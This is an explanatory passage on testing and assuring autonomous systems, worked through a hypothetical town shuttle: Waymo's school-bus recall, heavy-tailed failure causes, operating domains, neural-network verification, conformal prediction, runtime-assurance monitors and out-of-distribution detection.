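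If the track results match the simulation, the engineers add another component, such as the braking software, or widen the conditions and start again. A mismatch usually means that an assumption in the simulation was wrong. For example, the detector may miss dummies on the track that it found in the simulator, because the simulated sunlight was too weak. The engineers then correct the simulator and run the large batch again. They continue until they have tested the whole shuttle in realistic service.

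The guidebook calls the difference between simulated and real conditions the *reality gap*. A simulator may leave out uncertainties that matter in the real world or oversimplify the people and machines around the system. Its builders may also lack accurate data. Sensor readings are hard to simulate, especially in changing weather. Some decision software works properly only in real time and may behave unrealistically when a simulator speeds it up.

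Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work in which even crude simulation revealed faults in a robot's navigation, so a simulated failure is worth investigating. A simulated pass is weaker evidence because the simulator may have left out whatever would have caused a failure.

In this cycle, if the simulator wrongly shows that the detector copes well with some condition, the engineers set that condition aside and never check it on the track. They can guard against this by reserving some track time for conditions picked at random from those they set aside. By the 3/p rule, if the detector passes in 60 such conditions, they can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 5% of the rest. These random checks don't help with conditions that nobody put into the simulator. Simulation and closed tracks test only "things you have thought of", as Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon who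 works on the safety of self-driving cars, put it in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), his slides for a NASA workshop.

### Waymo and the school buses

Real traffic contains things that nobody thought of, so developers keep learning after release. Waymo's experience with school buses shows that such learning can be substantial but slow. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends a stop sign from its side, because children may be crossing.

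Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. It then sometimes concluded that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's signals were still active. Tests of the old feature alone would probably not have revealed the fault, which appeared only when the feature acted on the new predictions.

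Waymo's monitoring of its fleet detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. They installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. The company filed a recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

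By January 2026, Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, Texas, at least four of them after the correction, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (2026). Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Both school districts asked Waymo not to carry passengers while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo replied that its cars met thousands of school buses a week without a collision and that its performance had improved materially since the update.

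At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The correction had dealt with cars that wrongly moved on by themselves, but here a person made the wrong decision. The NTSB is still investigating.

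In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix was complete, and it will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

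The fact that most of the incidents came after the correction is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, and NHTSA's earlier investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. The later period could therefore contain most of the incidents even if they had become several times rarer per week. NHTSA hasn't published the total or a rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the correction helped.

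Correcting a known fault can be difficult. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman (2026) notes that training a system on the situations it got wrong may not fix the mistake. He cites a *Wired* report on a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct, but presents this as speculation.

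### A hundred causes or a hundred thousand

Even if every fix worked, test driving a system and fixing the failures found could make it much safer or barely change it, depending on how many different causes its failures have.

Suppose two systems each fail once per 100,000 miles. One has 100 possible causes of failure, all equally likely, and the other has 100,000. Whenever a cause produces its first failure, the engineers remove it completely and introduce no new fault. If a system has k causes, each one appears on average once every k × 100,000 miles. The chance that a given cause hasn't appeared after m miles, which is also the share of the original failure rate that remains, is

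e^(−m / (k × 100,000)).

In the system with 100 causes, each cause appears once per 10 million miles, so about 37% (e^(−1)) of the system's failures remain after 10 million miles. In the system with 100,000 causes, each appears once per 10 billion miles, so 99.9% of the failures remain after the same distance.

| Miles driven | Failures left, 100 causes | Failures left, 100,000 causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
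| 10 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 50 million | 0.7% | 99.5% |
| 1 billion | almost none | 90% |
| 10 billion | almost none | 37% |

At the pace of about 50 million miles a quarter that Waymo's fleet reached in 2026, 10 billion miles would take 50 years.

Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) makes this point with different numbers. Two systems each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drive a billion miles in testing. If the first has 100 kinds of surprise, the engineers see each kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. If the second has 100,000 kinds, they see only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman calls a distribution with so many rare events *heavy-tailed* and concludes that it could keep a simple process of driving, failing and fixing from working.

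Real systems probably have both common and rare causes of failure, and their early progress can be misleading. A system might have half its failures come from 50 fairly common causes and the other half from 50,000 rare ones, with each cause as frequent as in the example above. After 50 million miles, engineers would have removed nearly all the common causes, and the distance between failures would have doubled to about 200,000 miles. Another 450 million miles would raise it only to about 210,000.

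Engineers can tell which situation they are in from their records. Over the first 10 million miles, the system with 100 causes would fail about 63 times, because repairs prevent repeats. The other would fail about 100 times, almost always from a new cause. Engineers can also use the Good–Turing estimate to distinguish the two situations from a log of events that nobody has yet acted on.

The strongest reply to Koopman is that a good repair can remove more than one cause. If the 100,000 causes fell into 100 families of 1,000, and each repair dealt with a whole family, the second system would improve as quickly as the first. One of Koopman's own examples suggests that such families exist. His team found that an early detection system had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction sites. Training on yellow clothing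 might have fixed its response to both raincoats and builders' jackets. The school buses are evidence against this reply, because cars kept passing them for at least one reason that the original correction didn't address.

How far repairs generalise has to be measured, and it probably differs between systems. Koopman (2026) expects that developers won't solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future, because there are too many rare situations and many of them are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a system may have seen plenty of people, poles and stop signs without learning that a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign calls for different behaviour from a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. He thinks developers should ask whether they can catch enough of these situations to accept the risk from the rest. Because some will always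 remain, he also wants vehicles to detect surprises as they happen, which is the task of live monitors.

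## Bounding uncertainty with limits on use and with proofs

The shuttle's engineers can protect the town from some rare situations they have not yet found. They can keep the shuttle out of conditions it handles badly, which prevents many of those situations. They can also prove that a part of the shuttle behaves correctly for every input in a certain set, including inputs nobody has tried.

### Writing an operating domain

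According to SAE International, an engineering association whose definitions the car industry uses, an operating domain can limit the surroundings, place and time of day, and can require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that the automated shuttles then in service typically kept to fixed routes, low speeds or both.

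A restriction is only useful if somebody can tell whether it holds. The town's shuttle might have this written domain:

| Condition | Limit | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | The four-kilometre loop | Satellite positioning and a map |
| Time | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | Clock |
| Speed | 25 km/h, or 10 km/h beside the school | Wheel sensors |
| Visibility | At least 50 metres | Cameras and lidar, which fog also impairs |
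| Road surface | No snow or ice | Thermometer, and wheel slip once the shuttle brakes |
| Events | No processions or road closures | Notice from the town to the control room |

The shuttle can always check the time and its own speed, but it may not detect that a wet-looking road is icy until it tries to stop.

The table is incomplete, as any list of conditions in an open town would be. Marko and colleagues note that engineers still have to end the list somewhere, because they need a finite specification to build to.

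### What the shuttle gains

If the shuttle takes half a second to recognise an obstacle before it brakes, it stops within about 2.7 metres from 10 km/h and 11.5 metres from 25 km/h. At 10 km/h it can avoid a child who steps out five metres ahead. It can also avoid an obstacle that nobody listed, provided the shuttle brakes for it.

Unlike a taxi, which has to cope with every street in town, the shuttle follows a fixed four-kilometre route. The engineers can learn it thoroughly by walking it, recording each blind corner, and having the shuttle pass each one thousands of times. But the route does not limit who or what will be on those streets.

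Weather limits help most when failures cluster in a few conditions. Suppose thick fog affects 2% of laps, and the shuttle fails on one lap in 100 in fog and one in 10,000 otherwise. Its overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0003,

or about one lap in 3,400, and two-thirds of the failures happen in fog. If the shuttle never runs in fog, the rate falls to one in 10,000 at the cost of 2% of its laps. The engineers don't need to know why it fails in fog.

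### A weapon that takes school buses for armoured vehicles

Charles Trumbull, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, gives an example in which limits on use matter more than the machine's accuracy. It comes from *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), an article published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy. An imaginary drone circles over a chosen area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. In tests it recognises armoured vehicles 99% of the time, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

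How bad this is depends on what the drones encounter. Suppose a batch detects 20 armoured vehicles and 50 school buses during a school day. On average, the drones will attack about 20 armoured vehicles and five buses, so about one attack in five will be on a bus that may be full of children.

Trumbull suggests sending the drones out only at night and programming them to stay at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) away from schools, where buses usually park. If 48 of the 50 buses are in school car parks, the drones will detect the other two and attack 0.2 on average, and at night those two will almost certainly be empty. These limits reduce the risk to children without making the drones any better at recognising buses.

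The two limits restrict use by different amounts. In an area of 100 square miles with 20 schools, the 500-foot circles take up less than 1% of the ground. Flying only at night rules out about half of every day, and the enemy can move its vehicles in daylight.

Both limits also rest on assumptions about buses that may not hold in war, when a town might use its school buses to evacuate people after dark. The drone's error rates may also change at night, because darkness alters what its sensors receive, and Trumbull notes that a system trained on artificial data may perform differently in a new environment. If the drone also mistakes fire engines for armoured vehicles and nobody has tested it on them, keeping it away from schools won't protect a fire station. A commander can reduce some of the remaining harm by choosing a smaller warhead, but only if the developers built the drone to allow this.

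The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants governments to make limits of this kind compulsory. Its *Autonomous weapons* recommends limiting the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and confining some weapons to situations without civilians. ICRC (2026) repeats these proposals and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict.

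The effects of limits on time and area multiply. Trumbull also describes a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours, which is 2,400 square-mile-hours. One that searches four square miles for an hour covers four square-mile-hours. If unexpected vehicles appear at a steady rate, the smaller, shorter search will meet roughly 1/600 as many. Because that search is short, a commander who surveyed the area just before launch will also still have a fair idea of who is there.

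### Where a limit stops helping

The fog calculation assumed that the shuttle always detects fog. If it fails to detect fog on a quarter of the foggy laps and keeps driving, it fails on about one lap in 6,700, instead of the one in 10,000 calculated for its written domain. Some boundaries are harder to detect than fog. Black ice looks like a damp road, and a camera with a smear of dirt on its lens may miss part of the street without any sign of a fault. Marko and colleagues therefore want vehicles to determine at all times whether they are still inside their domain, which requires monitoring in use.

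Conditions can also change while a vehicle stays within its domain. Marko and colleagues mention the arrival of e-scooters, new traffic rules, and the face masks that pedestrians wore during the Covid-19 pandemic. None of these would break a rule in the shuttle's table, but the training data for its pedestrian detector may not have included masked faces.

Tighter limits make a system less useful. At 25 km/h, the shuttle spends a little under ten minutes of each 20-minute lap driving and the rest at stops. If the engineers imposed the school's 10 km/h limit on the whole loop, driving would take 24 minutes, and the shuttle would complete about 28 laps a day instead of 48. Applying that limit only to 200 metres beside the school adds about 43 seconds to a lap.

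Excessive caution can reduce safety. Marko and colleagues warn that a vehicle that makes very pessimistic assumptions may perform so poorly that other drivers take risks to get past it. The town also has to consider what patients will do on days when the shuttle doesn't run. If they walk to the hospital on icy pavements, the shuttle's safety record improves, but some of the risk moves to them.

### Proving that the shuttle can stop

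Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets a stated requirement in every case. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with testing, which tries only some of the cases. One method, *model checking*, automatically searches the possible states of a program. For example, if the shuttle's door controller has eight modes and five yes/no signals, it has at most 256 states, and a computer can check almost instantly that the doors never open while the shuttle is moving. Modern tools can handle very large numbers of states by treating many at once, though Tate and colleagues warn that some systems are still too large to analyse in a reasonable time.

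Such a proof has the form "if these conditions hold, the requirement holds". Tate and colleagues point out that the conditions easily become restrictions on the environment or the mission. For example, engineers who prove that the shuttle stops in time on a dry road have also specified an operating domain, because the proof doesn't apply on ice.

*Reachability analysis* extends this kind of proof to continuous quantities such as speed and distance. It works like this:

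1. Engineers describe every state in which the system might start.
2. They calculate all the states it could be in a moment later, allowing for every disturbance they consider possible.
3. They repeat the calculation from that new set of states until the period of interest ends.
4. They check whether any of the sets includes a forbidden state, such as a collision.

Suppose the shuttle starts to brake at about 25 km/h. Its speed sensor is slightly inaccurate, so its true speed is between 6.8 and 7.1 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 2.5 to 3.5 metres per second every second, depending on the load and the road.

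| Seconds of braking | Possible speed (m/s) | Possible distance travelled (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.8–7.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.3–4.6 | 5.0–5.9 |
| 2 | 0–2.1 | 6.6–9.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.6–10.1 |

The shuttle can't hit a person standing still 11 metres ahead. The calculation covers the infinitely many combinations of speed and braking force within the given ranges by following the extremes. In more complicated cases, the exact set of possible states has a complicated shape, so software encloses it in a simpler, larger set. If the larger set contains no collision, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the collision may exist only in the added space, so the analysis can't show whether the system is safe.

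The sets grow quickly when other people can move. A child who can run in any direction at up to three metres per second could be anywhere within nine metres of their starting point after three seconds, and a circle that size covers the width of most streets. A shuttle that stopped whenever its path crossed such a circle would never get through the market square. Engineers therefore assume a narrower range of movement, for instance that a person walking along the pavement won't suddenly sprint into the road, and the proof doesn't cover anyone who does.

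Engineers can narrow the sets by recalculating them during operation with the latest measurements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report edited by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables through partly unknown currents. The vehicle's developers verified the neural networks that interpret its sonar images, and ran reachability analysis during operation to account for uncertainty about the surrounding water.

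### Checking a neural network

A neural network is harder to verify than a braking formula. In a common design, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A small network shows how verification works. It has two inputs, a and b, each ranging from 0 to 1. One unit calculates max(0, a − b), another calculates max(0, b − a), and the output is their sum. Suppose engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

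Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output can't exceed 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows for both units reaching 1 together, which is impossible. The engineers can get a tighter bound by considering two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second unit gives 0, and if b is larger, the first unit gives 0. Either way, the output is at most 1. The two cases cover every possible input, so the engineers have proved the requirement.

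Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2^300 cases, or more than 10^90. Researchers therefore try to settle as many units as possible without splitting them into cases.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored its decisions in a table of more than two gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, and tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that took up less than three megabytes in total. Each network had 300 units and received five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It chose between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

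An earlier certification effort had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because distances and speeds vary continuously and a fault could lie between any two tested encounters. Their program instead searched for any input that broke a stated rule, and a completed search that found none proved that the rule always held. The program often needed to split only about 10% of the units into separate cases before it could resolve the rest.

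The researchers checked ten rules, most of them on one network and some on more than 40. For example, they proved for 42 networks that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in a specified range of positions and speeds. Proving a rule about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four. One search found an input on which a network broke its rule and its output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

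### The scale of proofs by 2026

These networks have since become a standard test for verification programs. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 checks on them, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

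For image networks, the usual requirement is *local robustness*. Engineers start with one image and prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. The overall winner, a program called α,β-CROWN, had these results on five sets of checks:

| Network | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
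| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classifiers for small images | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The object detector is the most similar to the shuttle's pedestrian detector. Its makers shrank it to make verification easier, and it works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. No program in the competition proved any of the traffic-sign checks. Language models are even harder to verify. Attention layers are one of their building blocks, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the behaviour of individual attention layers in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

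Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to resist small changes in every pixel. One trained against changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% of its classifications were both correct and robust. For the same design trained against changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

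The verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and gave more than 3,000 correct answers. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a network's actual output for an input very close to a boundary may differ from its output in the proof.

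### What the proofs leave out

A proof can be correct and still be about the wrong rule. One of Katz and colleagues' rules for distant aircraft was false for 35 of the 36 networks they checked. The developers decided that this was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which can be reasonable even when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues also left open whether an aircraft that followed the networks' advice would avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft fly.

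Engineers could write down the aircraft rules because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds. Marko and colleagues point out that writing rules for perception is much harder. The shuttle's detector should find every pedestrian, but nobody has a formula that picks out all the images containing one. The training examples are the closest thing to a definition, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe the same gap, in which a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too vague to formalise, while a statement about individual pixels has too little meaning.

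The shuttle's engineers could therefore prove that small changes in pixel brightness won't make the detector miss the child in a particular photograph. This would not prove that it will find a different child, or the same child in a pale coat against a low sun. They could also prove that the shuttle stops for any object its sensors detect. But when two people carry the mirror across the market square, the cameras show an empty road, so the shuttle doesn't stop even though the proof is valid.

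### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a weaker guarantee, but it works for models of any size and doesn't require understanding their internal structure. It adds a range to each prediction and guarantees that the range will contain the true value with a chosen probability.

Suppose the shuttle's software predicts where each pedestrian will be in two seconds. The engineers want a circle around each predicted position that contains the pedestrian's actual position at least 90% of the time.

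1. They finish training the software and stop changing it.
2. They record 99 pedestrians who were not in the training data.
3. For each one, they measure the error, which is the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
4. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8 metres.
5. From then on, they draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around every prediction.

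The next pedestrian's error brings the total to 100. If nothing distinguishes this pedestrian from the 99 before, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90%. In general, with n recorded errors and an acceptable miss rate of α, the engineers set the circle's radius to the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The circle then contains the pedestrian's actual position with a probability of at least 1 − α. This holds whether the software is good or bad, but bad software needs larger circles.

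Guaranteeing a low miss rate again takes a lot of data. For a miss rate of 1%, the engineers would have to use the largest of the 99 errors, perhaps 2.4 metres. For 0.1%, position (n + 1)(1 − α) would be the 100th error, but there are only 99, so they would need at least 999 pedestrians. A miss rate of one in a million would take 999,999. This is only about a third of what the 3/p rule would require, partly because the guarantee is an average over all the samples they might have recorded. With a particular sample of 99, the true coverage could easily be anywhere between about 83% and 95%.

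The guarantee is also an average over pedestrians. If nine in ten pedestrians are adults and the circles contain 94% of them, coverage is 90% overall even if the circles contain only 54% of the children. Engineers can calibrate separately for children, but they need enough recordings of children and software that can distinguish children from adults.

The most important condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the recorded cases and the new one would be equally likely in any order. This condition fails if the engineers record the 99 pedestrians in June and use the circles in January. Suppose snow makes people swerve and doubles every error. The 0.8-metre circles would then contain only the people whose June errors were below 0.4 metres. If 55 of the 99 were in that group, coverage would fall from 90% to about 55%, although the software and the calculation hadn't changed.

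An open environment can break the condition in less obvious ways. Pedestrians may walk differently once they learn that the shuttle always gives way, which can make the old recordings unrepresentative. Some versions of conformal prediction adjust to such changes by enlarging the circles when misses become more common. But they respond only after the misses have happened, and they can't draw a circle around someone the detector hasn't found.

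## Monitoring for unforeseen conditions in operation

A speed limit or a proof protects the town only while its conditions hold. Fog can come down while the shuttle is halfway round the loop, and the brakes can weaken over the winter. To act on such changes in time, the shuttle needs a *monitor*, a program that checks the system while it runs.

No monitor can look for a situation that nobody has thought of. But it can look for signs that conditions differ from what the engineers assumed, even if it can't tell why:

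| What the monitor checks | Example on the shuttle | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the shuttle is inside its operating domain | Visibility falls below 50 metres | Conditions that nobody wrote into the domain |
| Whether the assumptions of a proof hold | The brakes are weaker than the proof assumed | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
| Whether inputs resemble the training data | A camera image unlike any in the training set | A new object that looks like a familiar one |
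| Whether the software's decisions are steady | Steering commands that keep reversing | Steady but wrong decisions |
| Whether the records change over months | Emergency stops become more common | Changes that are rare or very slow |

### Handing control to something simpler

*Runtime assurance* combines a monitor with a switch and a simple, trusted fallback. Section 5.5.2 of the Department of Defense's guidebook describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with the authority to step in and bring the system to a safe condition. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea back to at least 1998, when control engineers proposed it as the *Simplex architecture*. One of those engineers, Lui Sha, later described it as using simplicity to control complexity.

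On the shuttle it could work like this:

1. Ten times a second, the main software, including the neural network, chooses a speed and a steering angle.
2. The monitor, a short conventional program, measures the shuttle's speed and uses the lidar to find the nearest solid object in its lane. It doesn't identify the object.
3. The monitor calculates a trigger distance from the speed.
4. If the object is farther away than that, the main software stays in control. Otherwise the switch disconnects it, and the fallback brakes to a stop.

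The trigger distance is

v × t + v² / (2a) + m,

where v is the highest speed the shuttle could be doing, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, a is the weakest braking the engineers expect, and m is a margin.

Suppose the lidar reading is up to 0.1 seconds old, the monitor and switch need another 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need 0.3 seconds to take hold, so t is half a second. When the speed sensor shows 25 km/h, the true speed may be 7.1 metres per second, and the brakes may slow the shuttle by only 2.5 metres per second each second. The margin is 1.2 metres, which allows for a metre of clearance and a small lidar error. The trigger distance is then 3.55 + 10.08 + 1.2, or about 14.8 metres. With typical brakes, the shuttle would stop within 11.5 metres, but a switch set to that distance would act too late if the brakes were weak.

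| Speed | Trigger distance |
| --- | --- |
| 10 km/h | 4.4 m |
| 15 km/h | 7.1 m |
| 20 km/h | 10.6 m |
| 25 km/h | 14.8 m |

The rule can't prevent a collision with someone who first appears inside the trigger distance. If parked cars hide a child until the shuttle is five metres away, it can stop with the full margin only if it is travelling at about 11 km/h or less. The shuttle therefore still needs the 10 km/h limit beside the school, even with the monitor.

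ASTM's aviation standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers this arrangement for drones with software that engineers can't certify in the traditional way, such as a neural network. It defines *predefined bounds*, which the aircraft must never cross, and a *trigger threshold*, which engineers derive from those bounds. The monitor switches to the fallback when the aircraft reaches the threshold. For the shuttle, the bound is one metre from the object and the threshold at full speed is 14.8 metres.

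Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet the assurance standard that the main software's job would normally require. A short braking program can meet that standard more easily than a neural network can. This design also lets developers update the main software with little change to the certification. After an update, the shuttle's engineers would have to start counting clean laps again, but their proof that the wrapper stops the shuttle would still hold.

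F3269 also requires engineers to check that, in every condition where they want to use the system, a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can keep the system safe. If either is missing, they must add it or rule out operation in that condition. If spray cuts the lidar's range to 10 metres, for example, the monitor can no longer protect the shuttle at 25 km/h, so the engineers have to limit its speed to about 19 km/h or suspend the service. At the hospital's ambulance entrance the monitor works, but stopping there could do harm, so the shuttle needs a different fallback.

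The rule for returning control to the main software needs as much care as the rule for taking it away. The trigger distance shrinks as the shuttle slows, so after a moment of braking the object may be outside it again. If the main software regained control immediately, it could accelerate and trigger the fallback again, and the passengers would lurch back and forth. Engineers call this *chattering* and could prevent it by keeping the fallback in control until the shuttle has stopped or the object has left the lane.

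Other systems use the same structure with different fallbacks. When an aircraft's automatic ground-collision system takes over, it rolls and pulls up in a fixed manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). In another approach, the system keeps calculating a safe path from its current position and follows the last one it found if it can't find a new one, so engineers don't need to verify a fallback beforehand. In a German cargo-drone project that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the monitor checks only the drone's position. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

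According to the guidebook, runtime assurance lets testers try riskier scenarios because the wrapper can step in before a crash, but it makes the system more complicated, uses computing power and adds another component to verify. The guidebook calls it a significant challenge to define the boundary between safe and unsafe states and check it in real time. The shuttle's boundary is simple only because the monitor checks just the objects already in the shuttle's lane, not everyone who might run into it.

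### Checking the assumptions of a proof

The proof that the shuttle can stop assumes that its brakes slow it by at least 2.5 metres per second every second. A monitor can check this each time the shuttle slows for a stop. If the rate falls to 2.2, the proof no longer applies, even if the road is empty and the weak brakes do no harm.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, recommend working out when each assumption behind a safety proof matters. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. They list six assumptions behind its proof, such as that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts and that its obstacle detector never misses anything. Another limits the error in the measured distance to an obstacle. When the vehicle detects no obstacle,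 it doesn't use that distance, so the monitor can ignore that assumption.

When an assumption concerns something that nobody can measure directly, such as the true distance to an obstacle, a monitor estimates the probability that the assumption holds. The same researchers tested such monitors on two simulated vehicles in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021). One was an underpowered car that had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and the proof covered only the gentler of two possible slopes. The other was a vehicle that had to stay 10 to 50 metres from a pipeline, though one of its fins jammed in about a third of the runs. Each vehicle had two monitors, one per assumption, and the researchers multiplied their probabilities to get an overall confidence.

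They scored the monitors by *AUC*, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| First monitor alone (AUC) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone (AUC) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Both combined (AUC) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
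| Chance of staying safe with a broken assumption | 18% | 6% |

Combining the monitors clearly helped with the car but only slightly with the underwater vehicle. The last row helps to explain why the monitors predicted safety at all, since a broken assumption usually led to a failure in these simulations. By contrast, if the shuttle's engineers had proved their result only for perfectly dry roads, a monitor of that assumption would raise an alarm at every shower, even though nearly all laps in the rain would be safe.

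The combined monitors were also overconfident. In the worst band of confidence, the average gap between their confidence and the actual share of safe outcomes was about 18 percentage points for both vehicles. Tuning the monitors towards caution fixed this for the underwater vehicle but not for the car, where one monitor's most confident predictions became less reliable. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

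### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Proofs rarely cover perception, so researchers have tried to detect when a neural network receives an input unlike its training data, which they call *out-of-distribution detection*. One common method treats an input as unfamiliar when the network gives none of its possible answers a high probability, for example when the shuttle's detector rates an object as 40% pedestrian, 35% cyclist and 25% vehicle. Another method raises an alarm when the network's internal representation of an image is far from those of its training images.

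*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither method measures quite the right thing. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has some feature that separates the two. The shuttle's detector might similarly rate the loose pony as 97% cyclist. A child half hidden behind a parked car is a familiar sight, but may produce uncertain probabilities and so a false alarm.

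In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The distance method scored an AUC of 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar images, barely better than guessing. Training hadn't required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented them alike. Larger networks, more data and combinations of several networks didn't solve the problem, because the networks were still learning to tell the familiar categories apart.

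A better method might exist, but there are mathematical limits on what it could do. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that, in several settings, no detector that learns only from familiar examples can approach the lowest possible error for every kind of unfamiliar input it might later meet, however many examples it learns from.

Suppose a detector has learned from thousands of street scenes and then receives an image that differs a little from all of them. In one town, such images show ordinary scenes in unusual light and the detector should accept them, while in another they show a new kind of vehicle and it should reject them. If the training data are the same in both towns, the detector gives the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in one.

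The difficulty is greatest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but the longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that it can remain when they don't. For detectors built from a standard type of neural network, learning is then possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, so this result doesn't rule out learning for the shuttle's detector. But the number of possible images is enormous, and the theorem doesn't guarantee success with any realistic amount of data.

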